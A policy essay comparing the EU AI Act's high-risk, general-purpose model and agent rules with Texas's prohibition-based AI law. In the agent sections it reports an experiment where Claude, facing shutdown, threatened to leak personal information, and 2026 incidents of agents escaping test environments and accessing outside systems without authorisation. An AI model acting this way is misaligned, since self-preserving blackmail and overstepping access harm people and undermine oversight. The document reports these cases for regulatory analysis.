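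Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessment if they follow official technical standards. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, AI in these products can still be high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this reading covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. The Commission's reasoning is sound, though, because a manufacturer could otherwise change its product's risk class by choosing to follow the standards.

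The AI Omnibus has since narrowed this route somewhat. Under the new wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside testing only because it might cause radio interference no longer meets the second condition.

The consequences of being high-risk also depend on the product. Makers of toys, lifts and other products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I must meet the Act's requirements directly. For cars, aircraft and other products covered by the laws in Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the EU is supposed to write the requirements into the product laws. The AI Omnibus also amended the separate regulations on machinery and civil aviation, and it gives the Commission until 2 August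 2027 to specify where a Section A law already protects people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's duties.

### Eight areas of use

Annex III mostly concerns decisions about people. The table gives one listed use from each area and a similar system that is not subject to the high-risk duties, either because it is not on the list or because an exemption applies.

| Area | A listed use | A similar system without the duties |
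|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance from a database of faces | Checking a traveller's face against the passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping a water supply safe | Protecting the supply solely against cyberattacks |
| Education | Deciding whom a university admits | Sorting applications by the level applied for |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping an applicant improve a CV |
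| Essential services | Pricing a person's life insurance | Pricing car insurance |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence for the police | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk posed by a person who wants to enter | Filing visa documents in fixed folders |
| Justice and democracy | Targeting political adverts at voters | Counting ballots |

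The list of uses is exhaustive, so a system in one of the eight areas is high-risk only if its specific use is listed. A university can use AI to plan its cleaning rota, for example, without taking on the duties for high-risk systems. Listed uses must still be lawful under other EU and national law, so police can use AI to judge evidence only if those laws allow it.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, test it and make sure that it complies before putting it on the market. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), deployers, such as an employer that buys a recruitment tool, must have trained people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is used to make decisions about them. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system in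 the workplace. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

### Classifying three systems

A provider classifying a system under Annex III starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The table applies the draft guidelines to three single-purpose systems.

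| Question | Tool that ranks job applicants | Credit score for a company | Tool that reformats application files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it does more than follow fixed rules |
| Is its purpose on the list? | Yes, recruitment | No | Yes, recruitment |
| Does an exemption fit? | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk | Exempt, but the provider must register it |

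A ranking tool compares CVs with a job description and gives the recruiter a "top 5". Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. The recruiter may overrule the ranking, but the European Commission still considers the use high-risk if the tool's evaluation appreciably influences the decision. A recruiter with 300 applications will probably read the top of the list first and may never reach the bottom.

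The credit score is based on a company's balance sheet and other business data. Annex III covers credit scores only for "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies, so the provider can stop at the second question. If the provider also offers the system for scoring individuals, the system becomes high-risk, because one listed purpose is enough.

The draft guidelines are confusing about company owners. The Commission first says the exclusion applies only if the system does not evaluate anyone's personal finances. It then says a lender may assess the creditworthiness of an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. If a café owner guarantees her company's loan and a bank's AI gives her a low credit score, she could lose her livelihood, yet under the second statement the system would not count as high-risk. The final guidelines should settle which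 statement applies.

The reformatting tool converts CVs to a common layout and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission places it within the listed use because it processes job applications, but exempts it because it does not evaluate them. The exemption would no longer apply if the provider added a label that marked some CVs as "useful" or sold the tool as part of a package that ranked applicants. The draft treats such a package as one system, even if it consists of linked agents, so a provider cannot avoid the duties by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts.

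### Exemptions, profiling and human review

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if its purpose is to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or finding duplicate files;
- improve the result of work that a person has finished, such as the tone of a campaign text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
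- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating an application for benefits.

These exemptions do not apply to the product route. The Commission does not want providers to test separately how dangerous a system is, so a harmless system that fits none of the four descriptions stays high-risk, and a system that fits one can be exempt even if some risk remains. This makes the exemptions easier to apply, but their scope depends on how narrowly regulators read words such as "preparatory".

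One example in the Commission's draft seems too generous. The draft would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But if the summary omits the one sentence that supports the claim, the official may not know to look for it. The exemption is safe only if officials read the original reports carefully, and an office that buys a summarising tool presumably wants them to spend less time doing that.

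None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. A system that checks a firm's hiring decisions for inconsistencies can be exempt if it uses anonymised records of past decisions, but it becomes high-risk if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that assesses a container from its route and contents does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

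Most systems that score or rank individuals will therefore be high-risk if their use is on the list. The applicant-ranking tool would be high-risk even if its provider could present the ranking as preparation.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider that adds a reviewer meets one of its duties but still has the others. This rule is sensible, and firmer than China's guidelines, which prescribe a "supportive" role for AI in government offices. Under the EU's approach, a system that recommends a decision on a person's benefits claim is high-risk even if an official signs the decision. Human involvement can still help to show that a system's task is narrow or preparatory, as with the medical summaries.

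### The provider decides

A provider does not need approval to claim an exemption. Before putting the system on the market or into service, the provider must write an assessment that describes the system's purpose, names the exemption and explains why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Omnibus would have abolished this registration, but lawmakers kept it.

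Providers have a financial reason to read the exemptions broadly, since neither they nor their customers have to meet the high-risk duties for an exempt system. National authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The registration database helps them find systems to check, and a cautious employer can consult it before buying. Osborne Clarke expects the exemptions to be narrower than many providers think, so some claims to an exemption will probably fail.

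The database has a large gap, however, because a provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III altogether, as with the company credit score, does not have to register it or write an Article 6(4) assessment. A provider that has a doubtful case and wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to claim that its system is outside the list rather than exempt, since that claim leaves fewer records.

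### Adding and removing uses

The Commission can amend Annex III itself by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the national governments can block. Under Article 7, it may add or modify a use only if both of these are true:

1. The use belongs to one of the eight existing areas.
2. Its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list.

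The Commission must judge the risk by considering, among other things, how many people a system could affect, whether they can avoid it, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether the result is reversible. It must also weigh the system's benefits. It can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. It must review the list every year.

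The Commission can also add or modify an exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that certain listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that the deletion is necessary to maintain protection. Annex I is harder to change, because lawmakers have to amend the product laws or add a new one to the annex.

The European Commission's draft guidelines describe its powers over Annex III but mention no occasion on which it has used them. The Commission has had little evidence to act on so far, because the duties attached to the list have not started. Providers have not had to report how the listed systems perform under the high-risk rules, and regulators have not had to enforce those rules.

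### Later deadlines

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for both routes.

| Route | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

One reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Without them, it has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing or data quality. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

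More than 110 EU-based businesses had also asked for a two-year pause, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission's delay with the guidelines strengthened their case, since it is hard to blame a company for failing to prepare when the Commission has not explained which systems the rules cover.

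The delay leaves the people whom these systems assess with less protection. Until December 2027, a firm can rank job applicants with AI without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties, although laws on privacy and discrimination still apply. Even after that, older high-risk systems are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer might therefore keep an old ranking tool for years, partly because a better one would bring new duties.

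### How well the list sorts

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that between 5 and 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems under the bill as it then stood. It found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent.

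The study is weak evidence about the share of high-risk systems in the economy, because appliedAI selected the systems rather than sampling them at random. It is better evidence that companies could not reliably apply the early text. Lawmakers have since changed the text, and the draft guidelines answer many of the questions companies had in 2023, so the 40 per cent figure should not be used to describe the present list.

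The list in Annex III is short but needs a lot of interpretation. The part of the draft guidelines that covers it runs to 147 pages, and some of its distinctions are very fine. A system that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the list if the jobseeker uses it privately, but a system that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. The Commission reasons that an employer or agency has power over the applicant, whereas a private tool stays under the applicant's control. But a private tool that steered women away from well-paid jobs would do much the same harm as an agency's system, and most of the women would never find out.

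The company that manages rented flats could also use a high-risk system without realising it. Ranking repair requests is not on the list, but the Commission treats a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers as high-risk, because the ranking affects their access to work. If the company's system chose among self-employed plumbers by scoring their past performance, it would probably fall under the employment entry. A system that only compared the plumbers' written quotes would normally fall outside that entry.

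### The case for a closed list

The Commission argues that the exhaustive list keeps the rules targeted and spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. A developer can check its product against a fixed set of uses, and a regulator cannot declare an unlisted use high-risk after it causes a scandal. This certainty helps small companies most, because they can't easily afford a lawyer's opinion on every product.

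One objection is that uses outside the list can also cause harm. Annex III covers cameras that identify people by their faces or the way they walk, but under the draft, the biometric entry does not cover a system that follows someone by a red scarf. The difference may hardly matter to a person whom cameras follow through a city for an afternoon. The Commission could add this kind of tracking when used in law enforcement if it found the risk comparable, since law enforcement is already one of the eight areas.

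The Commission could not do the same for AI companions. China has written special rules for them, but a companion that only exchanges text with lonely adults does not clearly fit any of the eight areas. Even if the Commission had good evidence of harm, it would have to propose new legislation, which would probably take longer than the eleven months that the ban on nudifiers took.

Lawmakers could instead have classed every system that poses a "significant risk" as high-risk, whatever its use. That would cover companions and red scarves, but providers would have to guess what "significant" means, as they already do with the bans. A better compromise would be to keep the closed list but let the Commission add new areas as well as new uses, subject to the same risk test and the same right of Parliament and governments to block additions. Companies could still look up their duties, and the Commission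 could respond to a serious new harm without waiting for a full amendment of the Act.

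## General-purpose systems and agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, but the maker of a general chatbot often has no particular purpose in mind. Lawmakers therefore wrote separate rules for the models underlying such products. The European Commission has tried to address the products themselves in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

### Duties attached to the model

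The Commission's original bill of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added a chapter on them later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The chapter applies to the company that puts a model on the EU market, called the provider, however its customers use the model. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

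The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread through the many products that use these models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

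C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 200 billion parameters it would need 1.8 × 10^25 and be over it.

With this test, regulators don't have to predict uses, and a developer can calculate the result before training starts. It is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. It also relies on companies to report honest figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about computation and test results.

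Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how, and lists four risks they must all examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They must also test how a model behaves as part of an agent with tools, because a model that answers single questions harmlessly may behave differently during a long task. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or withhold it.

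The code is voluntary. According to the preamble to the European Union's AI Omnibus, following codes of this kind does not create a legal presumption of compliance, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following this one does. A company can rely on the code to support its case, but a regulator can still disagree.

The law treats a model and a product that uses it as separate. If a small firm builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the small firm for the agent. The model and the agent may also have different supervisors. Under the AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the model, with exceptions for fields such as critical infrastructure and the courts. National authorities supervise most other systems. OpenAI's own chatbot is therefore supervised mainly by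 the AI Office, and the small firm's agent mainly by a national authority that may have very few staff.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines applies to systems that a provider presents as broadly useful. The European Commission would count high-risk uses as part of such a system's intended purpose, making the system high-risk, unless the provider's materials consistently limit the system or exclude those uses. The materials include instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents.

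A company that sells an office chatbot and wants to avoid the high-risk duties could describe the product in any of these ways.

| | Terms of service | Other materials | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer alone | Exclude high-risk uses | Offer "one assistant for every task in your business" | High-risk |
| Contradicted disclaimer | Exclude high-risk uses | Feature a happy customer who shortlists job applicants with it | High-risk |
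| Consistent exclusion | Exclude high-risk uses | Describe drafting, translation and scheduling, and repeat the exclusion | Not high-risk |

The exclusion also has to cover every listed high-risk purpose. If the company rules out recruitment everywhere but omits credit scoring, the chatbot can still be high-risk.

The law firm Gowling WLG reads the draft more strictly, advising that disclaimers and narrow descriptions will not help if a system is "realistically going to be used for high-risk purposes". On that reading, even the third version might fail, since some recruiters will paste CVs into any capable chatbot. The text better supports the milder reading, because the test in paragraph 12 depends on what the provider's materials present and exclude, and paragraph 10 defines foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose.

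The weakness of the milder reading is that the draft calls for clear and coherent wording but does not require the chatbot to refuse to rank CVs. The EU's new bans on intimate images are stricter, because an image generator that can make such images needs effective safeguards.

### Usage policies as private prohibition lists

A company that accepted the high-risk label for a general chatbot would have to manage the risks of recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and all the other listed uses at once, including uses that few of its customers want. Forbidding those uses is much cheaper. Paragraph 12 therefore gives providers a good reason to copy the EU's regulated-use list into their usage policies as a prohibition list. An employer's contract would then forbid it to rank applicants with the chatbot, even though the law would allow it to do so with AI if somebody met the duties.

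The wording of a policy can change the result. These two clauses are invented:

- Policy A forbids customers to use the chatbot to evaluate job applicants, students or borrowers, or for any other use in Annex III.
- Policy B lets customers use it in decisions about jobs, education and credit if a qualified person reviews each result.

The provider with Policy B would have a high-risk chatbot, because the policy permits the listed uses and human review does not take a system off the list, even though the review would probably catch some mistakes. Policy A would keep its provider's chatbot off the list, provided the rest of the provider's materials agreed with the policy. This difference is defensible, since a company that wants recruiters' business should meet the duties that come with it. But it gives a provider that relied on human review as its main safeguard a reason to stop permitting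 those uses.

A private list of this kind is also easier to change than a public one. The Commission has to follow a formal procedure to amend Annex III, whereas a company can rewrite its policy in a day. If the company has one policy for the whole world, customers outside the EU lose the same uses. The company usually enforces its policy by closing accounts, which it may be reluctant to do to a large customer. A provider with a strict policy and little monitoring could get the legal benefit of the prohibition and keep the revenue from customers who ignore it. National authorities and the AI Office could not detect this from the documents alone.

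### When the customer becomes the provider

Suppose the company that manages rented flats has a chatbot under Policy A and uses it to score the creditworthiness of people applying for a flat. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Paragraph 14 of the draft guidelines repeats this rule and states that it covers general-purpose systems. The chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

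The AI Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Policy A contains such a clause, which keeps the chatbot off the EU's list and also releases its maker from helping any customer who turns it into a high-risk system.

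Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The housing company could try to invoke this requirement, but a supplier whose policy forbids the use has little reason to sign.

Small firms may use a simplified form for technical documents, their quality management need only be proportionate to their size, and some may follow simplified rules for parts of it. This reduces paperwork, but it does not help a housing company find out what data went into a model that it rents by the month, or stop the supplier from replacing the model after the company has tested it. The company could write a risk plan and compare the scores with past tenants' payments, but it would struggle with the other duties. A small business would usually do better to buy a specialised credit-scoring product whose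 provider has accepted the duties.

It is also unclear how little a customer has to do to become a provider. If a manager pastes two applicants' bank statements into the chatbot and asks which applicant is the safer tenant, the manager has used it for a listed purpose once, perhaps without telling anyone. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain whether that counts as changing the system's purpose.

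### How the Act classifies an agent

The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and usually has an interface, and concludes that it is therefore an AI system. The law firm ECIJA, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), takes this answer as confirmation that the Act fully covers agents.

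The word "usually" leaves some doubt about agents that run in the background without an interface. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the Commission's reply to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, prompted questions about whether agents always qualify. The Act's own definition is a better place to start. It covers machine-based systems that have varying levels of autonomy and infer how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that agents meet every part of this definition, and that seems true even of an agent that silently moves files.

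In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considered agents to be covered mainly as general-purpose AI systems and by the transparency rules for generative AI. The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and require interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. An agent that telephones a plumber, for example, would normally have to say that it is AI. If the agent is not high-risk, the Act imposes few other requirements on the company that sells it.

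Paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines prevents providers from dividing an agent up to avoid the high-risk duties. Take a recruitment product with three linked agents:

1. The first extracts qualifications from CVs.
2. The second compares them with the job description.
3. The third invites the best matches to an interview.

The European Commission would treat all three agents as one high-risk system, because their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This would apply even though a provider might argue that the first agent only prepares files and the third only manages a calendar. A component stays outside the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not affect how anyone examines an individual case. A tool that books meeting rooms for the whole office would meet both conditions.

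However, the linked parts must together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, and the provider judges what is intended before the product goes on sale. This works for a recruitment package that somebody designed, but less well for one that an agent assembles itself.

### Uses and tools that nobody listed

Suppose the housing company asks a general agent to find a reliable tenant for an empty flat. The agent looks up the applicants' payment histories and ranks the applicants by their ability to pay. The provider had excluded credit scoring, and the company never asked for it. The agent chose this listed use while running, after the only point at which the Act requires a provider to classify the system. A regulator might hold that the company had changed the system's purpose, but the company may not know how the agent reached its answer.

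Tools that a customer adds later cause a similar problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of a customer service agent that answers questions and pays refunds, which is not high-risk but becomes so if someone integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. The same applies to an accounting agent that processes invoices. In both cases the software may hardly change, and the person who connects it may be an office administrator who does not know about Annex III.

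The paper recommends that providers keep an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. It also recommends enforcing limits on the agent's permissions in ordinary software outside the model, so that the model cannot expand its own access. The permission limits are more dependable, because they still block unauthorised actions when someone connects another database and the inventory becomes out of date.

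The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. Once these requirements apply in December 2027, they would in effect ban such agents from the listed uses, even though Annex III is meant to permit those uses on conditions.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that some of the requirements make sense for agents. High-risk systems must be accurate, for example, which assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so several allocations could be reasonable.

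They also describe an Anthropic experiment in which the harm came from the agent's methods. Researchers placed the model Claude in a simulated business and gave it a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude read in company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment is good evidence that a list of uses can miss the danger, because nothing in the assigned use suggested blackmail. Because the setting was artificial, it is hard to tell from the experiment how often agents would do this in a real office.

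Responsibility is hard to assign when several companies are involved. The model's developer knows most about the model, the agent's maker about the tools, and the customer about the setting. The Act calls for them to pass information along, but the developer cannot warn of a risk that arises only after someone else combines its model with a particular mailbox and payment account.

### Whether the existing terms are enough

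*AI Agents Under EU Law* also answers much of this criticism well. It treats the lack of a definition as deliberate, because a law that named particular designs would need constant updating. The Act already refers to autonomy and adaptation, and the draft technical standard on risk management takes both into account. A recruitment agent is high-risk for the same reason as any other recruitment tool. Rules specific to agents might also tempt companies to describe their products as something else.

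The reply convincingly answers whether the Act covers agents. It is less convincing on which duties apply to them, since an agent can be an AI system and still fall outside the high-risk list. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models fills part of this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them with tools. It does little about an agent that runs on a smaller model, even one with access to a company's bank account.

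The Future Society, a policy institute, concluded that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work at the institute, so the paper's criticism and the institute's are not independent. Official work on agents has been slow, though. The European Commission says the AI Office has included the evaluation of agents' safety and security in a call for tenders. Uuk reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to make agents one of its work streams.

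Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose adding rules about actions. A "traffic light" system would authorise an agent's tasks in stages according to their operational risk, and a statute would list legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. This prohibition list would apply whatever purpose the agent was sold for. If it included dismissing an employee, for example, a general assistant could not do so even if its maker had never considered personnel work. China's 2026 policy similarly reserves some decisions for the user but does not list them. A statute would have to list them, and its wording would need to cover an agent that prepares a dismissal and leaves a manager only to press a button.

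### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious challenge in applying the Act to agents has come from accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, does not apply because nobody was using either system for any of them. The Commission has relied on the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August.

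The AI Office first used its new powers that month, when it demanded information on security, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The first round of requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

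In November the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for the whole approach because a provider that cannot follow what its agent is doing cannot reliably tell a regulator or customer what the agent is being used for.

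Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it is still assessing the two companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales for breaking the rules on models.

The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission has the authority to act. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess a model's risks includes the risks of testing it, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models protects Hugging Face from an agent only after its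 release, and not during earlier tests, when the developer knows less about what the agent will do.

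## Texas: everything allowed except a few intended harms

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is closer to a pure prohibition list than the EU AI Act is. It bans seven purposes and puts almost no duties on private companies with other purposes. A Texas property manager can use AI to rank repair requests and to score prospective tenants' creditworthiness. The credit scoring would make its system high-risk in the EU.

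### Seven banned purposes

The bans in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* differ in whom they bind and how much intent they require.

| What the Act bans | Whom it binds | Intent required |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging people to harm themselves or others, or to commit crimes | Everyone | Intentional aim |
| Giving people a social score that may lead to unfair treatment or infringe their rights | State and local government | Intent to assign a score |
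| Identifying individuals without consent from biometric data or images gathered online, if the gathering would infringe their rights | State and local government | Purpose of identifying someone |
| Infringing a person's rights under the US Constitution | Everyone | Sole intent |
| Discriminating unlawfully by race, sex, age, religion, disability or another protected trait | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent |
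| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Developers and distributors | Sole intent |
| Holding sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Developers and distributors | Intentional development or distribution |

The two bans that apply only to government leave large gaps. A housing company that moved tenants down its repair queue because of their social media posts would probably break the EU's ban on social scoring, but not the Texas one. A public university could also score its students, because the Act's definition of government excludes universities.

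The biometric ban is narrow even for the police. The Act's definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs or video recordings, so officers could apparently compare faces in their own camera footage with their own files without breaking the ban. An older Texas law requires private companies to get consent before capturing someone's fingerprints or face geometry for commercial use.

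The Act also requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, though a state agency may skip this disclosure in a year when the legislature gives it no money for it. Only the legislature can add a ban. The Act overrides city rules on the use of AI, and the advisory council it creates may not issue binding rules.

### The wider bill that came first

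Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, proposed a much broader law, *H.B. No. 1709*, in December 2024. He also sponsored the version that passed.

| | The 2024 bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Reasonable care, yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers | No such category |
| Manipulation | Banned if harmful distortion is the aim or the effect | Banned only if someone aims at self-harm, violence or crime |
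| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| Unlawful sexual images | Bans any system "capable of producing" them | Bans systems built or distributed solely for them |
| People affected by a decision | May appeal and demand an explanation | No such right |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | 60 days |

The ban on sexual images went from too broad to too narrow. The first version could have outlawed most image generators, while the Act's version doesn't cover any general image editor, because the editor's maker can always point to another purpose. The EU's test of adequate safeguards falls between the two in scope.

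The high-risk duties would have applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. Fortune (2025) predicted "massive implications" for recruitment. But under Capriglione's definition, a substantial factor had to weigh more heavily than any other. The duties would not have applied to an employer that gave an AI score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent. The definition of "consumer" also excluded people acting in an employment context, so it was arguable whether it covered job applicants.

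*Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth*, a January 2025 opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, objected that the bill would raise costs in every industry. In *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (2026), the lawyer Bryan Driscoll attributes the bill's failure to pressure from industry and the Trump administration's opposition to heavy regulation. Capriglione filed the narrower bill in March 2025, and the Senate passed it with no votes against.

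### One hiring tool, with and without intent

Suppose an employer in Dallas receives 1,000 applications, half of them from people aged 40 or over. Its AI tool recommends interviews for 200 of the younger applicants and 100 of the older ones, so it selects older applicants at half the rate of younger ones.

In the first case, the tool's maker wanted this result. Its emails show that customers had asked for young staff and that engineers trained the tool to give lower scores to applicants with long careers. The maker has broken the ban on discrimination. The employer has broken it too if it deployed the tool to get the same result, but not if it knew nothing about the plan.

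Only the state attorney general can enforce the ban, and rejected applicants cannot sue under the Act. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the maker in writing and wait 60 days. If the maker corrects the violation in that time, changes its internal policies and sends a written statement with evidence, the attorney general cannot sue.

If the maker does nothing, the penalty depends on whether a court considers the violation curable:

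- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one;
- $2,000 to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

The Act does not specify how to count violations. If older applicants had got interviews at the same rate as other applicants, 100 more of them would have been interviewed. If a court treated the tool as one incurable violation, the maker would owe at most $200,000, apart from any daily penalties. If it counted each of those 100 people as a separate violation, the maker would owe between $8 million and $20 million. A state agency that licenses the company could also suspend its licence or fine it up to $100,000 after such a judgment, if the attorney general recommended it.

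In the second case, nobody intended the result. The maker trained the tool on the employer's past hires, most of whom were young, and it learned to prefer similar CVs. The older applicants lose just as many interviews, but under the Act a "disparate impact", meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to show intent, so the attorney general has no case without other evidence of intent.

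A maker that discovers the pattern and keeps selling the tool falls between these cases. The words "by itself" allow a court to consider what the maker knew, and the Act also requires courts to interpret it broadly. Driscoll expects the first investigation of this kind to force Texas courts to reconcile the two provisions.

Other laws still apply to unintended discrimination, but they offer weaker protection against discrimination by age. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. The US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the Act can cover unintended effects, though employers have a defense if they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers Texas, have since ruled that employees can bring such claims but job applicants cannot. Federal law more clearly protects applicants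 against unintended discrimination by race or sex. In 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give cases about unintended effects low priority, so applicants must rely more on their own lawsuits.

The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill reported testimony that AI may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, so lawmakers knew about unintended bias when they wrote a ban that covers only intentional discrimination.

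### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer set out the general argument for this default in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. In his view, people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a strong case that they will cause serious harm, and governments should deal with most problems as they appear. Defenders of the approach usually give three reasons.

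The first argument is that officials cannot foresee every good use of AI, such as ranking repair requests. This is a strong argument against a positive list but a much weaker one against the 2024 Texas bill. The bill required no approval and would have attached duties to important decisions about people, whatever new product was involved.

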